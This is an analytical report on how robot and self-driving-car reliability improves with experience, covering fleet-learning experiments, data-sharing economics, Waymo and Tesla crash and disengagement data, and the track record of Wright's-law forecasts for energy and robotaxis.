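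In all five tasks, however, the smallest fleet ended up with a worse policy than it started with. The drops for flowers and folding could be due to chance, but success in phone packaging fell from 79.2% to 50.8% with four robots, and with eight it still ended below where it started. Yu and colleagues suggest that a few robots don't produce a wide enough range of successes to cover the policy's failures. An operator with only a few robots might therefore do better to leave a policy alone than to retrain it this way.

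In stool assembly, learning from human corrections did even more damage when only one robot took part, reducing success from 63.3% to 1.7%, perhaps because the policy adapted too closely to one workstation and one operator. Corrections from four or eight robots raised success to 80%, but with 16 robots it was 63.3%, the same as before the corrections. People may not have been able to watch and correct that many robots well.

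### What learning rate the experiment implies

Between 16 and 96 robots, the failure rate in phone packaging fell from 13.3% to 1.7%. That is an eightfold drop from a sixfold rise in experience, so

b = ln 8 / ln 6 ≈ 1.2

which is a learning rate of about 55%, higher than the rate for transistors.

This estimate depends on very few failures, 16 in 120 trials for the smaller fleet and two in 120 for the larger fleet of 96 robots. One more failure in the larger fleet would have lowered the learning rate to 48%, and one fewer would have raised it to 66%. When chance in both sets of trials is taken into account, the 95% range for b is about 0.35 to 2.4, or learning rates of 22 to 81%. The two results alone aren't enough to tell whether the curve is close to Wright's or far steeper than that of any major industry.

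The other fleet sizes narrow the range. A line fitted to all six, with more weight on the more precise results, gives a learning rate of about 46%, but part of that slope comes from the smallest fleets' poor results. The four fleets that improved on the starting policy give about 45%, with a 95% range of roughly 21 to 62%. These ranges account only for chance variation in the tests. The researchers report one policy for each fleet size, so the results don't show how much a second training run with the same number of robots would differ.

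Other tasks improved at different rates. Doubling the fleet from 16 to 32 robots reduced stool assembly failures only from nine to eight, while phone charging failures halved with each of the last two doublings.

The same curve may also not hold for a fleet that works longer instead of adding robots. The software kept only recent successful packaging attempts, about 100 for every four robots. In the 96-robot run, each robot made about 100 attempts, so most of the earlier ones were no longer in the training data by the end. A larger fleet gave the policy a wider range of recent experience, which 16 robots working six times as long might not have matched.

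### The people behind the practice

The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, and the robots made 9,834 attempts. Operators had to judge about 24 attempts a minute and reset the table after each one. When they went to lunch, the whole fleet stopped for an hour. About 65 robots were moving at any time during the rest of the run.

The fleet lost much less time to breakdowns. The 30 incidents affected 22 robots but took up only 1.3% of the fleet's working time, because the other robots kept working. Yu and colleagues estimate that the fleet would have made only a third as many attempts if each policy update had waited for every robot to finish.

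A fleet doing paid work would have to get these labels some other way, perhaps from customers or from software that recognizes success. It would also have to recover from its mistakes, since nobody would be there to put a dropped phone back on the table. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that no system for learning from experience yet runs without a person. If labeling and resetting take a fixed amount of work per attempt, the number of people has to grow with the fleet, and their wages could limit how much experience the fleet collects.

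### When a few hours of practice are worth hundreds

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy for all eight of its tasks. The team also included AgiBot researchers. Four tasks involved restocking groceries. The other four were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, and each typically took three to five minutes.

The project began with 652.5 hours of recordings, including about 337 hours of demonstrations, earlier robot attempts, and 188 hours in which people explored how the tasks could go wrong. Sixteen robots then practiced for four hours, adding about 60 robot-hours. A policy trained only on demonstrations scored 0.76 on average, compared with 0.88 after training on all the existing recordings and 0.95 after the fleet's practice. For the longer tasks, the score is the average over the steps, with half credit for a step that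 went imperfectly or needed a second try.

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy according to the results of its actions. An attempt receives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A second network learns to predict how likely an action is to lead to success, and training shifts the policy toward actions with higher predicted chances. This lets the policy learn from failures as well as successes. People still judged the outcomes and took over when a robot needed correcting.

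The practice cut the shortfall from a perfect score by 58% while adding only about 9% to the hours of data. If every hour counted equally, the exponent would be about 10 and the learning rate 99.9%, which is absurd. An hour of a policy's own practice probably improves the policy much more than an hour of earlier recordings, because it contains the mistakes the policy currently makes.

Pan and colleagues found that three hours of practice with corrections improved a partly trained model more than 80 additional hours of demonstrations. The practice raised its success at restocking from 57.1% to 80.0%, while the demonstrations raised it from 57.6% to 61.2%.

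The learning method also affects how much a fleet gains from an hour of practice. Wang and colleagues found that a method that learns from human corrections scored 0.85 after about 60 robot-hours. RECAP, a method for learning from experience and corrections that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) developed in *π∗0.6*, also scored 0.85, after two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each. Both fell three times as far short of a perfect score as the new method did. The comparison is not entirely even, because the new method also learned from the recordings of people exploring mistakes. The researchers did not vary the number of robots, so their results don't give a learning rate for fleet size.

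### What pooling changes

If a thousand robots pool their experience, each can learn from a thousand times as much work as it could alone, a gain of about ten doublings. At a 20% learning rate, that would cut the failure rate by 89%. The fleet also gains as much experience in one hour as a single robot would in six weeks of continuous work.

Pooling provides this advantage only once. After that, a fleet of constant size learns like a factory with constant output, with each doubling of cumulative experience taking twice as long as the last. The table assumes a 20% learning rate and compares a constant fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 5,000 hours a year, with a fleet that starts at that size and doubles every year.

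| Years of operation | Constant fleet: total hours | Failures compared with year 1 | Growing fleet: total hours | Failures compared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million | 100% | 5 million | 100% |
| 2 | 10 million | 80% | 15 million | 70% |
| 4 | 20 million | 64% | 75 million | 42% |
| 8 | 40 million | 51% | 1,275 million | 17% |

A constant fleet of a million robots would have the same percentages as the constant fleet in the table. It would have fewer failures from the start but take just as long to halve them.

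A fleet has two advantages over a factory. A new robot can start with the latest policy, much as the car plant's second shift started with the first shift's procedures. The tests on robots outside the training fleet show that this works for machines of the same model. A fleet also wouldn't lose what it had learned when business slowed down, as Lockheed did, because a saved policy doesn't get worse while the robots are idle. The policy can still become outdated if the products or workplaces change in the meantime.

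### Why a thousand robots may count for less

Experience from one kind of robot may be of little use to another. Zhang and Deng explain that a policy that outputs joint angles suits only one arm's geometry. It is easier to share a policy that outputs small movements relative to the hand's current position, but if the hand slips or lags, every later movement starts from the wrong place. Motors also respond differently to the same command. Even robots of the same model vary. In the 96-robot run, two succeeded in most of their attempts while two others failed in most of theirs.

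Robots that share a policy also share its mistakes. Two warehouse workers seldom misread the same label in the same way, but a thousand robots running one policy may well do so. A bad update could cause failures across a whole fleet within minutes, so an operator has good reason to try each update on a few robots first.

Similar robots in similar places also produce repetitive data. If the outcomes of any two robots have a correlation of ρ, then n robots provide as much information about the average failure rate as

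n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent robots. With a correlation of just 0.01, a thousand robots are worth about 91 independent ones, which is 6.5 doublings over a single robot instead of ten. No number of such robots would be worth more than 100. The formula is for measuring a failure rate, so it is only a rough guide to learning.

Robots can lose old skills during retraining, much as factories can lose what they have learned, and developers try to prevent this by continuing to train on old data. During their fleet's practice, Wang and colleagues drew about half of each training batch from their original recordings and did not change the part of the policy that interprets images and language. Performance did not get worse on any of the eight tasks, but they tested only those, so the policy may have lost skills that it wasn't practicing. Pan and colleagues consider it an open question how a fleet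 can keep adding new skills without losing old ones.

### Sharing data between companies

Pooling data across a whole industry would give every company more experience, but companies with less data would benefit more. At a 20% learning rate, two companies with equal amounts of data would each double their experience by sharing and cut their failures by 20%. If one company had 100 times as much data as the other, the smaller one would cut its failures by 77% and the larger one by only 0.3%, so the larger one would lose most of its advantage.

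Even equal companies may refuse to share data. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) analyzes two identical companies that choose how many machines to deploy in each of two periods. A company with K machines produces K × η(N), where η(N) is the output of each machine and rises with N, the amount of data from the first period. N is the company's own first-period deployment if the companies keep their data separate, and the total for both if they share it.

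When the price of what the machines produce is fixed, sharing data makes both companies better off. They still deploy too few machines early on, because neither counts the benefit of its data to the other. Sharing doesn't necessarily increase early deployment. Each company has a reason to deploy more if additional data keeps making machines much more productive, but it has less reason to collect its own data if a rival's already provides most of the possible improvement.

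When the companies compete for the same customers, sharing data raises the output of both and pushes down the price. Suppose sharing lets each company produce 20% more from the same machines. If a 1% price cut raises demand by 2%, the price has to fall by about 9% to sell the extra output, and revenue rises by about 10%. If a 1% cut raises demand by only 0.5%, the price has to fall by 31%, and revenue drops by 17%. In the second case both companies would rather keep their data to themselves, although customers would benefit if the companies shared it.

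Tong and Manea therefore argue against requiring all companies to share data in every market. Their model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how much robot companies would gain or lose. It also assumes that a rival's data is as useful as a company's own. Chipmakers learned only a third as much from a rival's output as from their own, and data from a robot with a different body might be even less useful. If companies keep their data separate, the total number of robots will overstate the experience behind any one policy, so forecasters should count each fleet's hours separately.

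## Self-driving cars: failures and crashes against miles driven

Self-driving cars provide the longest public record of machines that learn gaining experience. California has collected reports of their failures during testing since 2014. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, publishes how many miles its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. Failures in testing fell steeply for several years, but the rate of injury crashes in driverless service has since fallen slowly, if at all.

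### Disengagements in California

A disengagement occurs when a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car being tested, or when the system hands over control. California has required companies with testing permits to report each year how many disengagements they had for safety reasons and how far their cars drove.

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), analyzed the first 26 months of reports, which covered 1.1 million miles and 5,328 disengagements. On logarithmic axes, disengagements per mile fell in a fairly straight line as cumulative miles rose, with a correlation of −0.87. Banerjee and colleagues still placed the whole industry in a "burn-in" phase, because no company had come close to eliminating disengagements.

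The correlation overstates how closely any one company followed an experience curve. Waymo drove 95% of the miles and had a median rate about 100 times lower than its competitors', so part of the correlation reflects the difference between Waymo and the other companies. Both variables are also calculated from miles, which can make them correlate even without learning, as in Bennett and Snyder's artificial data.

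The trend within a single company is more informative. Waymo's median disengagement rate fell nearly eightfold over three years. Volkswagen, Bosch and GM's Cruise did not show the expected decline, although Bosch and Cruise described their disengagements as planned tests. Banerjee and colleagues found that the companies with the worst rates improved most over a given distance, probably because they still had easy faults to fix. Across the industry, about a third of disengagements came from hardware or ordinary software rather than from the learned components, so training on more driving data would not have prevented them.

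Waymo has the longest useful series:

| Year | Miles driven in California | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,000 | 1,200 |
| 2016 | 636,000 | 5,100 |
| 2017 | 353,000 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 1.3 million | 11,000 |
| 2019 | 1.5 million | 13,200 |
| 2020 | 0.6 million | 29,900 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 8,000 |

The best year for fitting an experience curve is 2018, because Waymo also gave its total road mileage across the country, which rose from 4 million to 10 million during the year. Miles per disengagement rose from 5,595 to 11,017, so

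b = ln(11,017/5,595) / ln(10/4) ≈ 0.74

This is a learning rate of 40%, twice the rate for Wright's airplanes.

Other choices of years and miles give very different answers:

| Years compared | Measure of experience | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2017 | All road miles, 2.5 to 4 million | 12% |
| 2017 to 2018 | All road miles, 4 to 10 million | 40% |
| 2017 to 2018 | California miles, 1.4 to 2.7 million | 52% |
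| 2015 to 2020 | California miles, 0.4 to 4.8 million | 60% |
| 2015 to 2021 | California miles, 0.4 to 7.1 million | 37% |

Waymo's disengagement rate barely improved in 2017. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of the industry, counted 63 disengagements in 352,545 miles, or one every 5,596 miles, compared with one every 5,127 miles in 2016. Adding 2021 to the longer series lowers the learning rate from 60% to 37%, because Waymo's cars went only about a quarter as far between disengagements as they had the year before. This does not necessarily mean the cars drove worse, since Waymo was moving its testing into the middle of San Francisco and had introduced a new generation of vehicles.

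Waymo also wrote in its 2018 update that it looked for locations that would challenge its cars, and that disengagements there were "actually a good thing" because they exposed problems to fix. Its disengagement rate could therefore get worse while it was learning quickly.

Road miles may not be the right measure of experience. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* describes how the company turned each disengagement into hundreds or thousands of simulated variations, changing details such as the speed and position of other cars. By the end of 2018, the company's cars had driven more than 7 billion miles in simulation, about 700 times as far as on roads.

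### Why California's metric misleads

The number of disengagements depends partly on the judgment of safety drivers, who initiated about half of Waymo's disengagements in the early reports. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that drivers may take over less often as they come to trust a car, even if the car has not changed. There is also some evidence that drivers become less alert. Banerjee and colleagues found that they reacted slightly more slowly as test miles accumulated, though the correlation for Waymo was only 0.19.

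Companies also decide which events to report. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counts every time the automated mode switches off, while California's rules cover only certain safety-relevant events. The paper simulates what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and records whether the car would have hit anything. A simulated collision is a better measure of failure than a takeover, but it depends on how well the simulator predicts what other people would have done.

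The link between miles and disengagements also seems to have weakened over time. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an early study that found a strong correlation between autonomous miles and accidents, and a later one, using data up to 2019, that found accumulated miles mattered less. California has since moved to replace the yearly disengagement count with reports of system failures that affect driving.

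### Crashes without a driver

Crashes are a better measure of safety because they don't depend on a safety driver's judgment. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo compares its crashes per driverless mile with a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas. The benchmark for injury crashes adjusts for the roughly one-third that people never report to the police.

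The table gives the published reductions compared with human drivers. Each covers all of Waymo's driverless miles up to that date.

| Data through | Driverless miles | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | 85% | |
| June 2024 | About 22 million | 73% | |
| January 2025 | 56.7 million | About 80% | 85% |
| September 2025 | 127.2 million | 81% | 90% |
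| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 82% | 92% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 82% | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% | 95% |

Waymo (2023) announced the 85% reduction in injury crashes at 7.1 million miles, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) gives it as 80%. The reduction is based on only three Waymo injury crashes, which *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reports as a rate of 0.41 per million miles. Three crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.2 per million miles, so the starting point of the curve is very uncertain.

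The improvement in serious-injury crashes is also uncertain. Waymo's published rates imply three such crashes by September 2025 and no more by June 2026. The reduction relative to human drivers grew from 90% to 95% because the cars drove another 144 million miles without a serious-injury crash, while human drivers would have had about 28 over that distance. This is weak evidence of improvement, because even if the true rate had stayed the same, there would be about a 10% chance that all three crashes fell in the first 127 million miles. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report, so some recent cases may be missing.

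Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful result. Its total through June 2026 was just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need for such a result, even if it had no fatal crashes.

Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion about how Waymo compares with people. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and had 81% fewer crashes with injuries or deaths.

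Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, since nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside. This makes Waymo's injury rate lower than its driving alone would, but it would affect the trend only if the share of empty miles changed.

### Crash rates in each period

Waymo's published rates are averages since the start of driverless service. Subtracting each release from the next gives the rate for the miles in between. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

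| Period | Miles | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September 2025 | 127.2 million | 94 | 0.74 | 4.0 | 81% |
| October to December 2025 | 43.6 million | 28 | 0.64 | 3.7 | 83% |
| January to March 2026 | 49.9 million | 34 | 0.68 | 3.9 | 83% |
| April to June 2026 | 50.7 million | 27 | 0.53 | 3.2 | 83% |

The periods do not match exactly. Waymo added Atlanta to the comparison in its March 2026 release. This included miles it had left out in December, from before that quarter.

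Waymo's cars had 0.62 injury crashes per million miles in the last nine months, 16% fewer than before. Total mileage slightly more than doubled in that time. Fitting Wright's law to the two periods gives a learning rate of about 8%, with a 95% range of −6% to 18%. The data are therefore compatible with no improvement, but not with the 20% learning rate for Wright's airplanes or the 40% from Waymo's 2018 disengagements.

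About half of this small improvement disappears when Waymo is compared with human drivers, because the human benchmark also fell. That drop suggests that Waymo's newer miles were on safer streets. Relative to the benchmark, the learning rate is only about 4%.

Earlier data suggest faster progress. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. Injury crashes fell from 0.66 to 0.20 per million miles, but those rates are based on only about six and eight crashes. The injury rates are lower than Waymo's own figures partly because Teoh and colleagues left out many minor complaints of pain. The total distance Waymo had driven without a driver grew about fivefold in 2024, so the fall in police-reportable crashes implies a learning rate of only around 15%.

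*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates an industry-wide incident rate by dividing incidents from a public database by autonomous miles driven in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The rate declines slightly, but the decline is not statistically significant. This is weak evidence because the incidents come from several states, not just California, and range from crashes to software glitches.

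### New cities and harder streets

Waymo may have improved more than its overall crash rate reflects if its newer areas were harder to drive in. Its data for each city allow a rough test of this. The rates below are injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Up to September 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.84 |
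| Austin | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Atlanta | | 0.81 |

The rate fell in all four older cities, although only the drop in the Bay Area is too large to attribute easily to chance. Meanwhile, Los Angeles, which has the highest rate, grew from 20% of Waymo's miles to 29%. With the same mix of cities in the later miles as in the earlier ones, the overall rate would have fallen by 22% instead of 16%, and the learning rate would be about 11% instead of 8%. Expansion therefore made the improvement look smaller, but the curve is not steep even after adjusting for the change in mix.

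Waymo's results for 2023 and 2024 follow a similar pattern. In the IIHS data, police-reportable crashes per mile fell by 37% in Phoenix and 42% in San Francisco, but by only 33% overall, because Waymo had begun driving in Los Angeles and Austin. The rate in Austin was 3.6 per million miles, about the same as for human drivers, but this is based on only two crashes.

Within cities, Waymo does not seem to have moved onto harder streets. In the Bay Area, the human benchmark was about 7.9 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's driving up to September 2025, and about 5.6 for the miles it added later, although streets that are safer for human drivers may not be easier for software.

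When an operator expands to a new city, insurers have to set a price before it has a crash record there. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses Waymo's crash reports to study how to set that price. It puts the rate of reported crashes, including trivial ones, at between 4.8 and 6.3 per million miles in four cities. The range is wide mainly because the researchers had to estimate the miles driven in each city.

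### Crashes that other people cause

If other people cause most of Waymo's crashes, better software can reduce the crash rate only so far, because even a better driver can be hit from behind at a red light. Similarly, better software cannot prevent a delivery robot from failing when a customer gives the wrong address.

Waymo's crash types support this explanation to some extent. Through June 2026 its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected for human drivers. But they had 88 crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected. These made up almost half of the total.

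In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often than human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in 5 of its 64 police-reportable driverless crashes, and possibly in 5 more. Preventing all ten would have lowered the crash rate by just 16%.

Waymo has some control over these crashes, because a car that brakes smoothly and behaves as other drivers expect should get hit less often. Banerjee and colleagues describe an early crash in which a Waymo car stopped at an intersection and then crept forward to see traffic. The driver behind assumed it was turning and ran into it. The other driver was legally at fault, but a car that behaved less confusingly might have avoided the crash.

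Waymo's injury crash rate fell slowly even when front-to-rear crashes are left out. The rate for the remaining crashes was 0.39 per million miles up to September 2025 and 0.31 afterward. This 21% fall gives a learning rate of about 10%, only a little better than for all injury crashes. Unavoidable crashes caused by other drivers' mistakes make it hard to bring the overall rate down to zero, but they don't explain why the remaining crashes fell so slowly.

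### Changes in the human benchmark

Some changes in Waymo's published crash reductions come from changes to the benchmark, the human crash rate it compares against, rather than from changes in the driving. The Washington Times (2024) reported Waymo's figure of 73% fewer injury crashes when the company opened its online data hub in September 2024. That October, Waymo began adjusting the benchmark for where its cars drive. Robotaxis spend more time in dense areas, where people crash more often, so the adjustment raised the benchmark for injury crashes by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. With the new benchmark, the same crash record would have been a 79% reduction instead of 73%.

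At the same time, Waymo widened its definition of an injury crash to include reports of injuries of unknown severity, which made its results look worse. Waymo (2025) lists several earlier crashes that the company reclassified as a result. Both changes made the comparison fairer, but percentages from before and after October 2024 cannot be compared directly.

Waymo's cumulative crash rate rose from 0.41 to 0.74 per million miles, but the reduction relative to human drivers stayed around 80 to 85% because the early human benchmark was lower. The first comparison implies a benchmark of about 2.7 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.0 in September 2025. Waymo's first rate is based on three crashes, so the later increase may be due to chance.

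Waymo's crash rate per mile doesn't depend on the benchmark, so changes in the benchmark can't explain why that rate is flat. A forecaster who wants a learning rate should therefore start with Waymo's crash rates and use the benchmark only to check whether the driving became easier or harder. Minor crashes are no longer suitable for this, because NHTSA raised its threshold for reporting property damage in June 2025. Waymo has stopped comparing them with human crashes.

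### Releasing software at a chosen level of safety

Waymo may also be using its improvements to expand service rather than lower its crash rate. Before releasing new software, the company tests it against acceptance criteria and decides whether the remaining risk is reasonable. If an update makes the cars 20% less likely to crash on any given street, but expansion into more dangerous places makes the average mile 25% riskier, the overall crash rate stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

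An operator has good reason to behave this way, because once its cars are much safer than human drivers, it may earn more by serving another city than by making the existing service safer still. Waymo presents its steady record as an achievement. In CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), the company says its latest results stand out for "consistency of safety performance" as the service grows. Teoh and colleagues also conclude that Waymo is maintaining its level of safety as it expands.

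This explanation fits the data better than the others. Waymo's cumulative driverless mileage grew 38-fold between October 2023 and June 2026, or more than five doublings. At a 20% learning rate, its crash rate should have fallen by about 69% if its operating domain had stayed the same. Instead, Waymo expanded to more cities and served more of each one, and its crash rate stayed in the same range.

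The evidence is not conclusive, because slow learning would also produce a flat curve. Newer areas had lower human crash rates, which counts somewhat against the idea that Waymo took on more dangerous driving as it improved. But driving can be harder for software in ways that human crash rates don't measure, such as when road layouts are unfamiliar.

A fairer test would follow the same streets over time. Waymo publishes its mileage for areas of about half a square mile, along with the locations of its crashes. Researchers could choose the areas where it already drove in 2023 and calculate the crash rate for each later year to see whether the cars kept improving there, which is what a learning rate for reliability should measure.

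### Freeways

Waymo's comparisons with human drivers leave out freeways, where its cars have driven much less. In November 2026 the company had a serious failure there that its crash rates for city streets did not predict.

"Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (Fortune, November 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and the cars did not hit anything. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

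A police roadblock in front of freeway construction is a good example of the long tail of rare driving situations. It combines several uncommon things, including police cars moving slowly across lanes and a closed road that the map shows as open. The car also has to recognize why the police are there, because if it treats them as slow traffic, it may try to pass.

Waymo had already listed construction zones among the complex situations its cars had learned to handle in early 2017. Almost ten years and hundreds of millions of miles later, that experience did not carry over reliably to a closed freeway. Several cars made the same mistake, as one would expect in a fleet that shares its software.

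The incident does not appear in an injury rate because there was no crash, but regulators still responded by removing a whole category of road from the operating domain. One strange failure can hurt an operator more than a hundred ordinary ones, and average failures per mile may do little to predict it.

Keeping the cars off freeways stops failures there immediately, but no one will know whether the software has improved until the cars return and encounter another closure.

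### Tesla

Total miles do not seem to determine reliability on their own. Tesla owners have driven billions of miles with the company's Full Self-Driving software, far more than Waymo's cars have driven, but they watch the road and take over when necessary. Despite those miles, Tesla did not reach driverless operation before Waymo. When it began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, it kept an employee in each car to watch for mistakes.

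Tesla's record in California's disengagement reports is too short to show a trend. Banerjee and colleagues list 550 miles of testing in 2016, with 182 disengagements, or about one every three miles. Most later evidence comes from volunteers who log when they have to take over. Their records suggested several hundred miles between critical interventions for version 13 of Tesla's driving software, released in late 2024. AMCI Testing, a company that evaluates cars, had earlier driven about 1,000 miles with version 12.5, and its drivers intervened once every 13 miles on average.

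Most of that gap probably reflects different definitions of an intervention, since AMCI included many that the volunteers would not have called critical. The volunteers also choose their own routes, and the people who install a new version first may be unusually enthusiastic or demanding. A rise in the number of miles from one version to the next is therefore better evidence than the number itself, but it can't separate the effect of more driving data from the effects of new computers and a redesigned model.

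Tesla's own figures for crashes with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, go back further. The company reported one crash for every 3.34 million miles in the third quarter of 2018, 7.08 million in the same quarter of 2024 and 6.36 million in the same quarter of 2025. The crash rate about halved over those seven years, while Autopilot's mileage grew many times over, but it rose slightly in the last year.

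Critics object mainly to Tesla's comparison with the average American driver, who by Tesla's estimate crashes about once every 700,000 miles. People use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and Teslas are newer than the average car. Tesla counts only crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deploys, while the national figure includes milder ones. These objections affect the comparison with other drivers more than the trend in Tesla's own rate. But the trend is also an imperfect measure of the software, because when a car crashes with Autopilot on, both the software and the person supervising it have failed. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that supervision is monotonous and that many drivers trust such systems too much. If better software makes drivers less attentive, the crash rate might hardly change.

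Robotaxis should eventually provide cleaner data on crashes per mile. Tesla reported 14 crashes to NHTSA from its first seven months in Austin, over roughly 800,000 miles. That is about 17 per million miles, around three times Waymo's reported rate, although Tesla's cars mostly still had an employee on board. With so few crashes, Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 29 per million miles. Waymo's figure comes from a much more experienced service and partly from a period when companies had to report more of their trivial contacts.

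Calculating a learning rate for Tesla's robotaxis would require regular mileage figures as well as crash reports. According to IIHS, federal rules do not require companies to report their miles, and Waymo was the only company in its study whose data could be used to calculate a crash rate. Without mileage figures, outsiders can't tell from crash counts whether a fleet is improving with experience.

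## Forecasts of robotaxis and general-purpose robots, and how they turned out

Investors, banks and robot makers have forecast how quickly robots would become cheap, reliable and common. Most of the forecasts whose dates have passed concern robotaxis. Forecasts based on experience curves have been more accurate in energy, which helps show where the robot forecasts went wrong.

### Energy costs

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections from the models that inform climate policy. On average, the projections had the cost of solar power systems falling 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none had it falling as fast as 6%. The cost actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would have left the cost at 77% of its original level, while the actual rate left it at about 20%.

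Many of the models already included Wright's law. But modelers had also limited how fast solar power could grow and set floors on its cost, and real costs repeatedly fell below those floors. A 2010 forecast that used Wright's law without either constraint came much closer to the actual 2020 cost.

Experience curves have also forecast energy technology costs better than experts have. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) scored past forecasts for six energy technologies against costs in 2019. The ranges forecast using Wright's law or Moore's law contained the actual cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central estimates were closer. Both sets of forecasts underestimated progress in almost every technology. Anadon, one of Meng's coauthors, warns in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts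 underestimate the pace of technological change* that they tested only one period and that the technologies were related, so the result is weaker evidence than six independent successes would be.

Prices since 2020 provide another test. Solar modules cost about $0.20 per watt at the end of that year, and cumulative shipments have since roughly quadrupled. At a 23% learning rate, the price would have fallen to about $0.12 by the end of 2025, but it fell to $0.09, partly because of the glut. Battery prices fell less than predicted. The average pack cost $137 per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and $117 in 2026, a fall of about a third after inflation. Cumulative output grew at least fivefold, which at a 20% learning rate implies a fall of 40% or more.

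Two features of these successes matter for robots. First, Way and colleagues tested their method on four technologies whose costs had been falling, but they note that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant. Second, their forecasts assume a given level of future deployment, and their 95% range for solar electricity in 2050 still runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

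A new technology has no such record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how Sievert and colleagues estimated learning rates without one. They asked experts to rate a technology's complexity and how much each project needs customizing, then assigned it the learning rates of similar technologies. For solar, wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped 83 to 100% with actual costs. Forecasters must also decide how much regions and designs learn from one another. *The structure of technological learning* finds that this choice can substantially change forecasts for electrolyzers, which make hydrogen from water, even at the same learning rate.

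### ARK's robotaxi forecasts

ARK Invest has made some of the boldest forecasts based on Wright's law. It invests in the companies it writes about, including Tesla, and acknowledges in its disclosures that it has "an incentive to show you the best performing results".

Keeney (2017) set out ARK's early forecasts for robotaxis in *Mobility-As-A-Service*. Keeney, Korus and Maguire (2024) updated ARK's forecasts for Tesla in *ARK’s Expected Value For Tesla In 2029*.

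| Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Robotaxis on sale to the public | 2019 | Waymo opened a driverless service in October 2020 |
| 2017 | 50,000 miles per disengagement for Google's cars | 2019 | 13,200 |
| 2017 | Riders pay $0.35 a mile | 2020 | Still about $2 years later |
| 2017 | More than 100 billion robotaxi miles in the US | About five years after launch | Waymo had driven 127 million by September 2025 |
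| 2024 | Tesla launches a robotaxi service | Late 2025 | June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| 2024 | Tesla earns $603–951 billion a year from robotaxis | 2029 | Not yet due |

Keeney based the 2019 date on Google's disengagement reports. She assumed that the improvement from 2015 to 2016 would continue, slowing slightly, until the cars drove about as far between interventions as an ordinary car does between breakdowns. She extrapolated over time, but her forecast can be restated as a learning rate per doubling of total miles driven. The cars' total road mileage doubled three times in three years, from about 2.5 million at the end of 2016 to 20 million. Reaching 50,000 miles per disengagement would have required a learning rate of 54%. The actual rate works out to about 27%, well within NIST's usual range for reliability testing.

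The forecast got both the slope of the curve and the launch threshold wrong, but the errors partly canceled out, so the launch date was much less wrong than the curve. Waymo opened its driverless service without waiting to reach 50,000 miles, in a limited part of the Phoenix area where it could choose the streets.

The 2024 launch forecast also looks good at first. Tesla launched about six months earlier than ARK expected if a service with an employee in the car counts, and somewhat later if it doesn't. Keeney and colleagues were confident partly because they estimated that Tesla was collecting data about 110 times as fast as Waymo. More than two years later, Waymo was still driving about seven times as many driverless miles each week as Tesla.

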